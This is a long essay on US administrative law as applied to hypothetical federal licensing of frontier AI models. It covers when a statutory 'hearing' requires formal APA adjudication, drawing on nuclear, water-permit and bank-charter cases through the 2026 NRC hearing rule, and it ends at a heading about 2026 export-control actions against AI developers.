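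The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League and the Audubon Society of New Hampshire challenged the decision in the First Circuit in *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978). They argued that EPA had broken the APA's rules for formal adjudication. EPA replied that those rules did not apply, because the Act called for a "public hearing" without adding "on the record".

The court sided with the groups, reasoning that the statute's exact words mattered less than the kind of decision Congress had given the agency. EPA had to make findings of fact about one plant and then rule on one company's application, and the parties to such cases would often dispute the facts sharply. If EPA could look outside the hearing record, it might grant or deny the permit based on evidence that no court would see. The First Circuit therefore presumed that when a statute requires a hearing in an adjudication that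 courts can review, the hearing must be on the record unless the statute indicates otherwise.

For support, the court quoted the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the APA, issued a year after the statute passed. The manual stated the same presumption about hearings in adjudication, but its example was the suspension or revocation of an existing license. *Seacoast* applied the presumption to a first-time application, since the Seabrook company had never held the permit it wanted.

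The presumption changed the result because EPA's advisers had pointed to scientific literature that nobody had put in the record. The regional administrator had found too little evidence on how much heat the local species could tolerate, and the advisers answered that the literature contained many references to the subject. The court held that they could supply such information as witnesses but not as deciders, since otherwise the agency's staff would be making up for the company's failure to carry its burden of proof. It sent the case back to EPA. The company still got its exemption, which the First Circuit upheld in May 1979, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1979).

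The applicant in this case had argued against a formal hearing, and its opponents had insisted on one. If an AI developer successfully lobbied for a hearing "on the record" and the statute let outsiders take part, a rival company or an advocacy group could use the same formal rules to attack a license the agency had granted. But the closed record would also protect the developer, because agency engineers could not reject its model based on something they knew but had never put in evidence.

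### Freight cars and thorium

Five years before *Seacoast*, the Supreme Court had read the word "hearing" narrowly in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973). The case concerned the charges that railroads paid for using one another's freight cars. The statute let the Interstate Commerce Commission set these charges "after hearing", and the Commission accepted only written submissions. The Court held that this phrase did not trigger the APA's formal procedures and that the written submissions satisfied the requirement.

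The First Circuit thought this had little bearing on Seabrook because the freight charges case concerned a general rule. At a hearing on a rule, witnesses offer views and information much as they would to a legislative committee, and the agency may rely on other sources too. A hearing on one company's permit has a different purpose, so the court put less weight on the missing words.

The Seventh Circuit rejected that distinction for a nuclear license in *City of West Chicago v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983). Kerr-McGee had closed a plant in West Chicago, Illinois, that processed thorium, a radioactive metal, leaving about five million cubic feet of contaminated waste on the site. In 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission amended the company's license to let it demolish six buildings and store contaminated soil from elsewhere. The city demanded a formal hearing. The Atomic Energy Act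 required a "hearing" on request for anyone whose interest the amendment might affect. The Commission read the city's written objections and had Kerr-McGee answer them before approving the amendment.

The Seventh Circuit held that this was enough. It agreed that Congress can require a formal hearing without using the words "on the record", but said that Congress must then make its intention clear in some other way. The court found no clear sign of that intention in the Atomic Energy Act or its history. In 1977 it had required formal hearings on water permits like Seabrook's. It explained the difference by noting that the water statute's section on judicial review mentions decisions "on the record", while the Atomic Energy Act's does not.

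So the two courts started from opposite presumptions. When a statute required only a "hearing," the First Circuit presumed a formal one unless Congress indicated otherwise, while the Seventh Circuit presumed an informal one unless Congress clearly wanted more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which won the Seventh Circuit case, has adopted that court's view.

A dissenting commissioner had warned that the agency's reasoning could deny a formal hearing on far more dangerous projects, such as a plant handling material that someone could divert to a nuclear bomb. The Seventh Circuit replied that this argument "carries more weight with Congress than the courts". A court would probably give the same answer to people who argue that frontier AI requires formal hearings because it is dangerous.

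### Leaving the choice to the agency

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers. If "hearing" was ambiguous, the agency could therefore choose what kind of hearing to hold.

The D.C. Circuit drew that conclusion in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1989), a dispute over hazardous waste facilities that Congress had allowed to keep operating while they waited for permits. EPA could order these facilities to clean up leaks, and their operators had a right to a "public hearing". The agency used formal hearings to impose a penalty or suspend a facility's authorization. For an order to investigate a leak or take interim measures, it offered an informal hearing, with an agency lawyer presiding and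 no cross-examination.

Two waste companies objected, citing a 1984 footnote in which the D.C. Circuit had adopted a presumption like the First Circuit's. The court abandoned the footnote and said it would "make no presumption" about a statutory "hearing" and would let the agency resolve the ambiguity in the first instance. All the court's judges approved that passage, so it binds later panels. The court added that an agency probably could not read "hearing on the record" to allow informal procedures.

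EPA still had to give a sensible reason for its choice. The court rejected one of its reasons, the need for speed, but accepted that cleanup disputes mostly turn on technical data and policy, where cross-examining witnesses adds little. In *Seacoast*, the First Circuit had taken nearly the opposite view of technical evidence. It thought the experts' credibility mattered a great deal because the parties mostly accepted the raw data and disputed the experts' inferences from it. Disputes over AI models could be of either kind. Documents can show whether a laboratory ran 500 trials or 50, but two experts may look at the same trials and disagree about whether the model would help someone build a weapon, and questioning them in person might show which one had thought about it more carefully.

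The First Circuit gave up its presumption for water permits in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006). Dominion owned a power plant in Somerset, Massachusetts, that discharged warm water into Mount Hope Bay under the same sections of the Act. EPA had written formal hearings into its permit rules in 1979, after *Seacoast*, and removed them in 2000. In 2003 it proposed a permit without the exemption Dominion wanted, and it refused the company an evidentiary hearing, so this time the applicant relied on *Seacoast*.

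The First Circuit ruled against Dominion. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had held in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005) that a court's reading of an ambiguous statute must yield to a later, reasonable reading by the agency. The First Circuit reasoned that the *Seacoast* court had used a presumption only because it could not find a clear instruction from Congress. The statute was therefore ambiguous, and EPA's new reading prevailed. The judges added that they did not "disparage the soundness" of the older opinion.

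### The effect of *Loper Bright*

On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means, even where it is ambiguous. An agency's view may persuade them but no longer binds them.

EPA's informal permit hearings are probably safe for now. The majority in *Loper Bright* said it was not disturbing earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron* (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, reports that lower courts disagree about whether that assurance protects only the particular agency action that a court upheld or also the agency's reading of the statute. Judge Bumatay of the Ninth Circuit has suggested that it covers only the Supreme Court's own cases, which would leave the appeals courts freer to reopen theirs.

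No earlier decisions would have interpreted a new AI statute. If it required a "hearing" and the agency offered an exchange of papers, a court would have to decide what Congress meant. The developer would cite *Seacoast*, since *Dominion* set it aside only because courts then had a duty to defer to agencies, which no longer exists. The 1947 manual would also help, because *Loper Bright* gives extra respect to official interpretations issued around the time a statute passed. In the Ninth Circuit, the developer could add *Marathon Oil Co. v. EPA* (1977), another water permit case that required formal hearings. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Administrative Procedure & Practice* says the decision remains formally in effect.

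The agency would answer that these opinions interpreted a statute from 1972. A Congress writing an AI statute today would know that "on the record" is the standard way to ask for a formal hearing, and leaving the phrase out would suggest that it did not want one. *West Chicago* would support the agency, and it does not rely on *Chevron*, which was decided a year later. The D.C. Circuit's refusal to presume anything is still circuit law, although the court can no longer simply leave the answer to the agency.

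The most relevant ruling since *Loper Bright* favored formal procedure. Congress had required the Surface Transportation Board, which settles disputes over railroad rates, to hold a "full hearing" before deciding whether a rate was reasonable. The statute did not say "on the record", as Quimbee's *Union Pacific Railroad Co. v. Surface Transportation Board* points out. For smaller cases, the Board adopted a shortcut under which it would pick either the customer's final offer or the railroad's. The Eighth Circuit struck down the shortcut in August 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *Union Pacific Wins Test of Board’s Carrier Rate-Setting Rule* (2024) reported that the opinion cited *Loper Bright*. When the Board withdrew the shortcut the following May, it explained that the court had found that the Board lacked authority to set rates this way and that the shortcut conflicted with some of the APA's requirements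 for formal adjudication (Surface Transportation Board, 2025).

Those requirements could matter only if they applied, so the court evidently treated a "full hearing" as a formal one. That helps a developer somewhat, but "full hearing" is stronger than "hearing", and the case concerned railroad rates rather than a license. If a new statute required only a "hearing", the agency would still have the better argument, though a weaker one than before 2024.

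Congress could avoid the argument by letting the agency decide what kind of hearing to hold. Even after *Loper Bright*, courts must respect a statute that gives an agency discretion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. Congress can also define the hearing itself, as it did in the hazardous waste statute, which called for an "informal public hearing" on permits at which people could present written and oral views.

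### What section 558(c) gives an applicant

If the licensing statute didn't mention a hearing, a developer might turn to section 558(c) of the APA, which deals with licenses. Only the first of its three sentences helps someone who has never held a license.

Under that sentence, an agency that receives a license application must "set and complete" certain proceedings within a reasonable time and then decide. The proceedings are those "required to be conducted in accordance with sections 556 and 557", which govern formal hearings, "or other proceedings required by law". In *United States Steel Corp. v. Train*, a 1977 water permit case, the Seventh Circuit read this as giving license applicants a right to a formal hearing. The First, Fifth and Ninth Circuits disagreed, and the Seventh Circuit abandoned its earlier reading in *West Chicago*.

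The majority view fits the text better. The sentence refers to proceedings that are "required", so the requirement has to come from outside it. If every license application needed a formal hearing, the words "or other proceedings required by law" would be almost redundant. The APA's definition of a license also covers registrations, memberships and many other routine permissions, and Congress can hardly have wanted a trial over each of them.

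The applicant is still entitled to a decision within a reasonable time. That could matter to a frontier developer, because a model may be out of date before a slow agency finishes reviewing it. A court can order the agency to act if the delay is unreasonable. The agency must also have "due regard" for the rights of interested parties and people the license would harm, so the sentence does not favor the applicant over its opponents.

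The second sentence protects license holders. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply with the law. It can skip both steps if the holder acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An AI agency would probably invoke safety often. A first-time applicant has no license to revoke, even if it is an incumbent and a refusal would hurt its business as much as a revocation would.

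Under the third sentence, a license for "an activity of a continuing nature" does not expire while the agency considers the holder's timely application for "a renewal or a new license". If an AI agency issued one-year trial licenses like the ones Nevada gave the slot machine companies, a developer that applied in time could keep operating after the year ended until the agency ruled on its application, even without a property interest in a further license.

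The words "a new license" do not help a licensed developer that has applied to release its next model, because the sentence only extends the developer's existing license and permits nothing that license didn't cover. Also, not every AI activity is clearly a continuing one. Running a model for paying customers is, but publishing a model's weights for anyone to download happens once, and no later decision can take them back. An incumbent gets nothing from this sentence either, so it would need a transition clause like the one Congress wrote for hazardous waste facilities.

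### A license that depends on tests

Even the words "on the record" do not guarantee a formal hearing. Section 554(a) exempts several kinds of decision, including "proceedings in which decisions rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections", and an AI license could well depend on tests.

Congress made this exception because it thought such methods were unsuited to a hearing. The early examples were pilots' certificates, the seaworthiness of ships, locomotive inspections and the grading of grain. If an inspector finds that a ship's radio doesn't work, the sensible remedy is to have a mechanic retest it. A hearing would add cost and delay, and the decision would still depend on the judgment of the person who had examined the radio. Officials at the time also read "solely" loosely, so the exception covered decisions that rested mainly on a test. The exception could apply even where Congress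 had provided for a hearing, as it had for pilots.

Suppose an AI statute required the agency to license any model that scored below a fixed danger limit on a named test, which the agency ran itself. A refusal would resemble denying a pilot's license after a failed exam, and the exception would probably apply. A developer that doubted the score could ask the agency to run the test again.

If the agency must instead decide whether a model is "reasonably safe", it might use the same test, but experts would have to interpret the score. They would have to say whether a model that does well on biology questions could help a novice in a real laboratory. They might disagree about whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or whether the developer's safeguards would withstand determined users. This is much closer to Seabrook, where both sides could accept the temperature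 readings and still disagree about how the discharge would affect fish. Such a decision does not rest solely on tests, so the exception should not apply.

The "shall issue" clause discussed earlier falls between these two examples. Its three conditions, on laboratory testing, danger scores and the security of the weights, all depend on tests or inspections, so the agency would have a good argument for the exception. A developer could respond that in the old examples a government inspector had seen the ship or the grain in person, while an AI agency relying on a laboratory's report would not have seen the model perform at all. That response would be stronger if the developer had run the tests itself, or if the dispute were about something other than the score, such as whether the laboratory had used an outdated version.

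Precise licensing criteria best support a developer's claim to a property interest, but if those criteria are test scores, they also make the developer more likely to be denied the formal hearing that Congress seemed to promise.

The exception removes only the APA's formal procedures. If the AI statute required a hearing, the agency would still have to hold some kind of hearing, and an applicant with a property interest could still ask for whatever procedures due process requires.

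### Military and foreign affairs functions

Section 554(a) also exempts adjudications "to the extent" that they involve "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions". This exception is too narrow to support the argument an agency could make that it covers every decision on a frontier model because all such decisions affect national security. An agency that licenses a chatbot for sale to American businesses is regulating commerce, not conducting a military or foreign affairs function, even if foreign spies might try to steal the model.

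Nuclear licensing gives some idea of when the exception for military or foreign affairs functions might apply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 2.701 Exceptions* allows alternative procedures in adjudications that involve these functions. The Commission used the military exception in 1980 in a case about Nuclear Fuel Services, whose plant in Erwin, Tennessee, made fuel for Navy reactors. An AI agency could make a similar argument about a model that a developer built for the Pentagon.

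The foreign affairs half of the exception is less settled. *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception* describes a split among the appeals courts over the parallel exception for rules. Some courts ask whether following the usual public procedure would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences", and others ask whether the matter "clearly and directly" involves a foreign affairs function. A refusal based on a treaty that limited frontier training might satisfy either test, but an ordinary refusal on safety grounds would probably satisfy neither.

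The words "to the extent" also suggest that an agency should exempt only the sensitive part of a case. If one of the agency's reasons came from classified intelligence and the other from published safety tests, the developer could ask for a formal hearing on the tests. Congress could handle the secret part separately. According to a Senate report on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission was to set up identical procedures in secret for information it could not safely publish, so the hearing would still take place, but in private.

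### Three ways to write the hearing clause

Suppose a developer applies for its first license under a statute that requires models to be "reasonably safe". The agency refuses because it thinks the developer's safeguards are too easy to get around, and the developer's experts disagree. What happens next depends largely on the words Congress used to say how the agency must decide applications.

| Wording | Likely procedure | Main uncertainty |
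|---|---|---|
| "on the record after opportunity for hearing" | Formal adjudication | Whether an exception in section 554(a) applies |
| "after hearing" | Probably an informal hearing, possibly on paper | Which presumption the court uses after *Loper Bright* |
| No mention of a hearing | A decision on the application papers | Whether due process requires more |

Under the first wording, a first-time applicant can insist on formal adjudication, including a decision based only on the hearing record, without having to prove a property interest. The agency would struggle to claim that a decision about safeguards rested solely on tests, and a civilian model would not trigger the military exception. If Congress wanted a hearing on the record without some of the APA's usual procedures, it would have to say so in the statute, because section 559 lets a later statute modify the APA only if it does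 so "expressly".

If the statute said "after hearing", the newcomer would get some chance to answer the agency's doubts about its safeguards, but probably no right to cross-examine the agency's experts. This wording is the most likely to cause a lawsuit over procedure before anyone considers safety. The newcomer's chances of getting a formal hearing would be best in the Ninth Circuit, where *Marathon Oil* still stands, and worst in the Seventh. The wording "after full hearing" would help the newcomer, because it would bring the statute close to the one in the railroad case.

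If Congress says nothing about a hearing, section 558(c) does not require one. The agency could deny the license on written submissions alone, giving only the minimum notice and reasons the APA requires. The first-time applicant could then argue only that the Constitution requires a hearing. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that the APA's formal procedures can apply when the Constitution requires a hearing, just as they can when a statute does. But the applicant would first need a protected interest, and it is uncertain whether a standard as loose as "reasonably safe" would create one.

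## Reactor licenses and bank charters: what applicants receive with and without a formal hearing

A formal hearing gives a first-time applicant less than it might expect. The APA relaxes several of its own rules for initial licenses, and agencies may cut back much of the rest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been cutting back its hearings since the 1980s, most recently in a rule that took effect on December 3, 2026. An applicant with no right to a hearing gets much less. The Comptroller of the Currency once refused a national bank charter in a short letter, and the Supreme Court found its explanation sufficient.

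### Fifty years of reactor hearings

Under section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interest may be affected by a reactor license can have a hearing on request. The NRC must also hold a hearing on every application to build a power reactor, even if nobody opposes it. For most licenses, the section does not specify what form the hearing must take.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, chose to run its licensing hearings like trials. Lawyers took depositions and cross-examined the other side's experts, and some hearings lasted as long as seven years, according to Selya's opinion in *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States of America* (2004), a First Circuit decision. Congress had told the Commission to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and a study cited in Cyr's *Re-Examination of the NRC Hearing Process* (1999) traced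 the trial format to fears that promotion would bias the Commission's judgment of safety. A regulator inside a department that also promotes American AI could face the same suspicion.

Karen Cyr, then the NRC's general counsel, advised the commissioners in a paper that informal reactor hearings were lawful. Section 189a requires "a hearing" without adding "on the record". In 1962 the congressional committee in charge of atomic energy rejected a proposal to authorize informal procedures because it thought the Commission was already free to use them.

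But two later statutes suggested that Congress thought section 189a required formal hearings. In 1962 Congress let three-member boards preside over hearings "notwithstanding" the APA's rules on who presides at formal ones. In 1978 it provided that, "notwithstanding section 189a", nobody could demand an on-the-record hearing over a nuclear export license. Both clauses would have been unnecessary otherwise. Cyr answered that drafters often add such clauses as a precaution, and that a court would give more weight to what Congress meant in 1954. She still warned the commissioners not to assume they would win in court.

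Whenever the NRC considered simpler hearings, its main difficulty was explaining away decades of practice and its predecessor's official position that the statute required trials. An AI agency that began with trials could face the same difficulty, and probably a greater one since *Loper Bright*, because courts give extra weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and kept.

Cyr also doubted that informal hearings would be much faster. Reactor cases took years mainly because the subject was complicated and the parties disagreed widely. One informal case, over a University of Missouri license, had also taken a long time.

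### What survived in the First Circuit

The NRC adopted informal procedures for most reactor cases in 2004. The new rules abolished depositions and written questions between the parties and required each side to hand over its expert reports and relevant documents. The presiding officer would question the witnesses. A party that wanted to cross-examine had to submit a plan and show that its questions were necessary for an adequate record. The NRC kept the old trial procedures for disputes about past events that turned on an eyewitness's credibility or somebody's motive.

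Public interest groups, supported by five state attorneys general, challenged the rules in *Citizens Awareness Network*, arguing that section 189a required hearings on the record. The First Circuit declined to decide that question, as other appeals courts had for years, because it concluded that the new rules would satisfy the APA even if the groups were right. The APA gives parties no express right to discovery, the power to demand evidence from the other side before a hearing. It guarantees cross-examination only where it is needed to bring out the facts properly, and the party requesting it must show that need.

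The court upheld the rules with some reluctance, calling the NRC's explanation for ending discovery "thin". It noted that the agency's own administrative judges valued cross-examination, partly because witnesses exaggerate less when they expect to defend their statements. A complete ban on cross-examination might well have failed, and the court said even the actual rules "may approach the outer bounds of what is permissible". It added that opponents could sue again if the NRC refused cross-examination in cases that needed it.

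Part of this reasoning applies poorly to an AI developer that has been refused a license. Selya thought the record would be complete without discovery because the applicant bears the burden of proof and has every incentive to submit its evidence. That works when the applicant has the important evidence. If an AI agency refused a license because its own testers had got past the model's safeguards, the agency would have the prompts, the transcripts and the records of failed attempts. The developer would depend on the agency to disclose them, including any that made the model look safe.

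### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the NRC removed some duplicate hearing rules, including one that repeated the APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions. The Federal Register's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) describes the savings as minor.

In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a policy that moves the hearing on an uncontested construction permit from near the end of the review to early in it. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes the new format as an informal meeting.

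The rule that took effect in December sorts contested cases into three tracks by complexity. Hearings start soon after the NRC accepts an objection for decision, without waiting for the staff to finish its technical review, and are no longer oral by default. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the safety standards stay the same. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, gives the target for finishing a case as 262 days after the hearing notice on the slowest track and 147 to 162 days on the fastest.

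In 1990 Congress expressly required the NRC to hold a hearing "on the record" before licensing a uranium enrichment plant. Cyr assumed in 1999 that only Congress could make those hearings less formal, but according to Gayed, the 2026 rule moves them to the streamlined procedures. The NRC has a good defense in *Citizens Awareness Network*, where the First Circuit held that an earlier version of those procedures met the APA's requirements for formal adjudication. A developer that persuaded Congress to write "on the record" into an AI statute might therefore get only an exchange of documents and some questions from a panel.

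The schedule may be a bigger problem for AI. Five months would be quick for a reactor that will run for forty years, but a frontier developer could easily see a competitor release a better model while it waits.

Most of these disputes involved opponents of a license that the NRC was willing to grant. NRC rules have also let an applicant demand a hearing when the staff turns it down. In January 2022 the agency refused Oklo, a start-up seeking its first reactor license, because the application lacked information the agency needed about possible accidents and safety systems. The NRC did not find the reactor unsafe. Oklo went back to work on a new application.

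Other agencies offer first-time applicants they refuse something closer to a trial. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses explosives dealers. Under ATF's *Initial application proceedings*, an applicant refused an initial license has 15 days to request a hearing, and the agency then arranges for an administrative law judge.

### What the APA guarantees, and what it relaxes

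Even if an agency adds no procedures of its own, the APA gives every party to a formal adjudication a neutral presiding officer, the right to present evidence and rebuttal, cross-examination where the facts require it, and a reasoned decision on the hearing record. The heads of the agency may preside instead of an administrative law judge, and for reactors Congress also allowed three-member boards, with one member who knows how to run a hearing and two with technical expertise. An AI statute could allow similar boards.

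To protect the record, the APA bars interested people outside the agency from privately lobbying the decision-makers about the merits of a case, including an application for an initial license. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the Ninth Circuit applied this ban to the President and White House staff, which could matter in a dispute over a famous AI model.

Three other rules are looser when the applicant wants an initial license. The U.S. Code sets out the third of them in section 557(b).

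| Subject | Usual rule in a formal adjudication | Rule for an initial license |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the evidence, section 556(d) | Parties may present oral or documentary evidence | The agency may require some or all evidence in writing if this prejudices no party |
| Separation of functions, section 554(d) | Staff who investigated or prosecuted the case may not help decide it | They may help decide it |
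| Preliminary decision, section 557(b) | If the agency's heads did not hear the evidence, the presiding officer first issues a decision or recommends one | The agency may issue a tentative decision, let another responsible employee recommend one, or skip this step if timely action "imperatively and unavoidably" requires it |

The loss of separation of functions would probably hurt an AI developer most. An agency engineer might spend a month attacking a model's safeguards, recommend refusal and testify at the hearing. If the agency were revoking a license, she would have to stay out of the decision. On an initial application, she can meet the head of the agency after the hearing and argue that the developer's experts are wrong, without the developer there to answer. Under *Seacoast*, agency advisers may interpret the record but may not add facts to it, though the developer would have trouble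 finding out whether she had complied.

Keeping such staff away from the decision can also deprive decision-makers of expertise. The NRC's own rules kept them away even where the APA did not require it, and Cyr reports that commissioners had long been unhappy about this because they often could not consult the employees who knew most about a technical question. Few government employees understand frontier models in depth. If all of them had worked on an application, the head of an AI agency might have no expert to consult.

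A developer that receives a tentative refusal can point out mistakes before the agency makes its final decision. If the agency skips the preliminary decision, the developer may not see the agency's reasoning until the final order. It can still submit proposed findings beforehand, but it has to guess which points are in doubt. An AI agency that wanted to skip this step because models age too quickly would have to find on the record that doing so was "imperatively and unavoidably" required, which is a demanding standard.

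The Attorney General's 1947 manual on the APA drew on the congressional committee reports and explained the special treatment of initial licenses on the theory that a first application often resembles rulemaking. A proceeding about past conduct has what the manual called an "accusatory flavor", and its outcome may depend on whether witnesses are truthful. An agency considering a new license mostly has to predict the consequences of granting it, which calls for technical and policy judgment. Written evidence is usually enough for that, and the agency's experts are useful advisers.

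This describes many AI disputes well. Whether a model would help a novice make a weapon is a prediction, and experts can disagree about it without either side lying. It doesn't describe a case in which the agency refuses a license because it believes the developer hid a bad test result. That is an accusation about past conduct, and the executives involved would want to face the witnesses against them. Cyr drew a similar distinction between a refusal to license a reactor operator based on test results and an enforcement case about an employee's intent. She thought cross-examination might matter much less in the licensing case.

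The APA does not make that distinction for licenses. It exempts every initial license from separation of functions and the usual preliminary decision, whatever the dispute is about. The developer accused of hiding results would do better under section 556(d), which lets the agency require written evidence only if no party would be prejudiced. An accused executive who couldn't question the accuser would have a good claim of prejudice.

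### Whether the next model needs an "initial" license

A developer's first license is plainly an initial one, whether the developer is a newcomer or an incumbent whose models have been on sale for years. A licensed developer with a new model is a harder case, and the best guide is the D.C. Circuit's *Chotin Towing Corp. v. Federal Power Commission* (1957).

Texas Eastern, a pipeline company, wanted to convert its Little Inch pipeline from natural gas to petroleum products and build substitute facilities for the gas. The Federal Power Commission approved the plan and skipped the preliminary decision, reasoning that it was granting an initial license. Opponents, including a towing company, asked the court to set the approval aside.

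The D.C. Circuit sent the case back. The APA does not define "initial", and the court reasoned that the word would be pointless if it covered every application by a company that already had a license. Texas Eastern's request to abandon the pipeline would change its rights under an existing license, so it was not an application for an initial one. The court described the request to build new facilities as an application for an initial license, although the company was already a licensee. The Commission could not use the looser rules for both requests just because it heard them together.

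If an AI statute licensed each model separately, a developer's next model would resemble the new facilities, and the agency could apply the looser rules no matter how many of the developer's models it had already licensed. A request to change the terms of an existing license would be more like the abandoned pipeline. For example, if the agency had licensed a model only for vetted laboratories and the developer now wanted to offer it to the public, the developer could claim the full protections of a formal adjudication, provided the statute required one.

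A developer that trains a licensed model further might call the result an amendment, while the agency might call it a new model. *Chotin* helps the developer a little, because the court said that exceptions to the APA's protections should not be read broadly. But the opinion is only a few paragraphs long and nearly seventy years old, and it concerned a pipe that was already in the ground. A statutory definition of "new model" would be a much safer guide.

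Congress could also license companies instead of models. A new model might then require only an amendment to the company's license, which under *Chotin* would probably not count as initial licensing. An established developer would get a stricter procedure than a newcomer applying for its first license, even if their models were equally dangerous.

### A bank charter refused by letter

All of this assumes that some law requires a formal hearing. No law required one in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). In 1967 a group applied to the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, to open one in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller considered a bank examiner's report and comments from interested parties, then refused in a brief letter. When the applicants asked him to reconsider, he ordered a second field examination and refused again, explaining that he could not find enough need for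 a new bank and listing the deposits of the institutions already in the area.

The banking statute did not require a hearing, and the Comptroller's regulations let him decide whether to hold one. The applicants sued. The Fourth Circuit thought the Comptroller's reasons were too unclear for a court to review and ordered a new trial, at which a district judge would hear fresh evidence about the application.

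The Supreme Court set that order aside. Neither the banking statute nor the APA required the Comptroller to hold a hearing or make formal findings. His explanation "may have been curt", but it gave the deciding reason, that the town's existing banks already met its needs. The lower courts had to judge that reason on the file the Comptroller had when he decided. If they could not follow his reasoning, they could ask him to explain it further, but they could not collect new evidence and decide for themselves whether Hartsville needed another bank.

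For an applicant in this position, the main procedural protection is section 555(e) of the APA, which requires the agency to give prompt notice of a denial and brief reasons for it. The agency need not give reasons if it is affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory. Section 555(e) also applies only after the agency has decided, so it gives the applicant no chance to respond to the reasons before the decision.

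An AI agency might satisfy a requirement to explain a denial with two sentences, for instance that its testers had repeatedly bypassed the model's safeguards and that it therefore could not find the model reasonably safe. The developer would know why its application was denied, but not necessarily how many attempts the testers had made, how skilled they were, or what the model had produced in response.

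### Why courts cannot add a hearing

The Supreme Court has largely barred judges from requiring more than two sentences just because a company has billions of dollars at stake. It did so first in a nuclear case, *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). During a dispute over a reactor license in Vermont, the Atomic Energy Commission made a general rule about the environmental effects of nuclear fuel and its waste. It held a hearing on the rule but allowed no discovery or cross-examination. The D.C. Circuit found these procedures inadequate for such an important question.

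The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, in the decision that established the rule against courts adding to the APA's procedures. The Court worried that if judges could decide afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies would not know in advance how much procedure was enough, and each would hold something like a full trial to be safe.

*Vermont Yankee* was about a rule, but in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) the Supreme Court applied the same principle to individual decisions, the kind a refused applicant would challenge. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency that insures private pensions, had taken over plans from LTV, a bankrupt steel company. In 1987 it ordered LTV to take them back, although they were underfunded by more than $2 billion. The Second Circuit had ruled that the agency should have told LTV what material it would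 rely on, given it an adequate chance to respond, and followed standards that LTV could find out beforehand.

The Supreme Court again reversed. The Second Circuit had not identified anything in the pension statute or the APA that gave LTV these rights. The agency had used informal adjudication, and the minimum procedures that section 555 sets for it did not include them.

A refused AI developer would want much the same things as LTV: to see the agency's test results before the decision, to have its own experts respond, and to know what score the model needed. After *LTV*, the APA does not entitle it to these if the statute provides only for a decision on the papers. The right to them would have to come from the licensing statute, the agency's own regulations, or the Constitution. Both Supreme Court opinions left room for constitutional claims. *Vermont Yankee* acknowledged that due process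 may require more when an agency's decision affects a very small number of people on individual grounds, a description that fits frontier developers well.

### What the refused applicant can still contest

The applicant can ask a court to set the refusal aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under section 706 of the APA. It might show that the agency ignored important evidence, considered something the statute did not allow, broke its own regulations, or gave a reason that the file contradicts. These grounds do not let a judge grant the license merely because the applicant has the better argument about safety.

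Courts are especially reluctant to overturn an agency's scientific predictions. The fuel dispute behind *Vermont Yankee* returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The NRC had assumed, for licensing purposes, that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment, while acknowledging that this was uncertain. The Court upheld the assumption, saying that a court must generally be at its most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". Courts would probably defer in the same way to an agency's forecast of what a new AI model might enable people to do.

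A formal hearing would not make the court much stricter about the facts. Courts review formal decisions for "substantial evidence" and informal ones for arbitrariness. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors* (1984), then-Judge Antonin Scalia explained for the D.C. Circuit that the two tests require the same amount of factual support, although the first sounds more demanding. After a formal hearing, however, that support must be in a record that the applicant has seen and had a chance to rebut, whereas after an informal decision the agency can rely on a file that the applicant may see for the first time in court.

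Winning in court may not produce a license either. The Supreme Court said in *Camp* that if a court rejected the Comptroller's finding, it should send the application back to him for another decision. The group had first applied six years earlier. The same remedy would be nearly useless to a developer whose model had become obsolete in the meantime, although a ruling on what the statute means could help with its next application.

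So the applicant needs to put its whole case in the file before the agency decides. For example, the agency might refuse a developer's license because it believes an outside laboratory used an outdated version of a safety test. If the application included a signed statement from the laboratory that it had used the current version, and the agency ignored it, a court could well find the refusal arbitrary. If the laboratory wrote the statement a week after the refusal, the court would normally not consider it. The developer would have to ask the agency to reopen the case, as the Hartsville applicants did, or apply again.

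## Export licenses and release clearances for AI models in 2026

A developer denied a license on written submissions alone can at least demand brief reasons and ask a court to review them. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in ways that gave the companies neither right under the APA. Congress had not passed a licensing statute for AI, so the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licenses under export control law, and White House offices asked OpenAI to withhold a model from the public.

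### The letter to Anthropic

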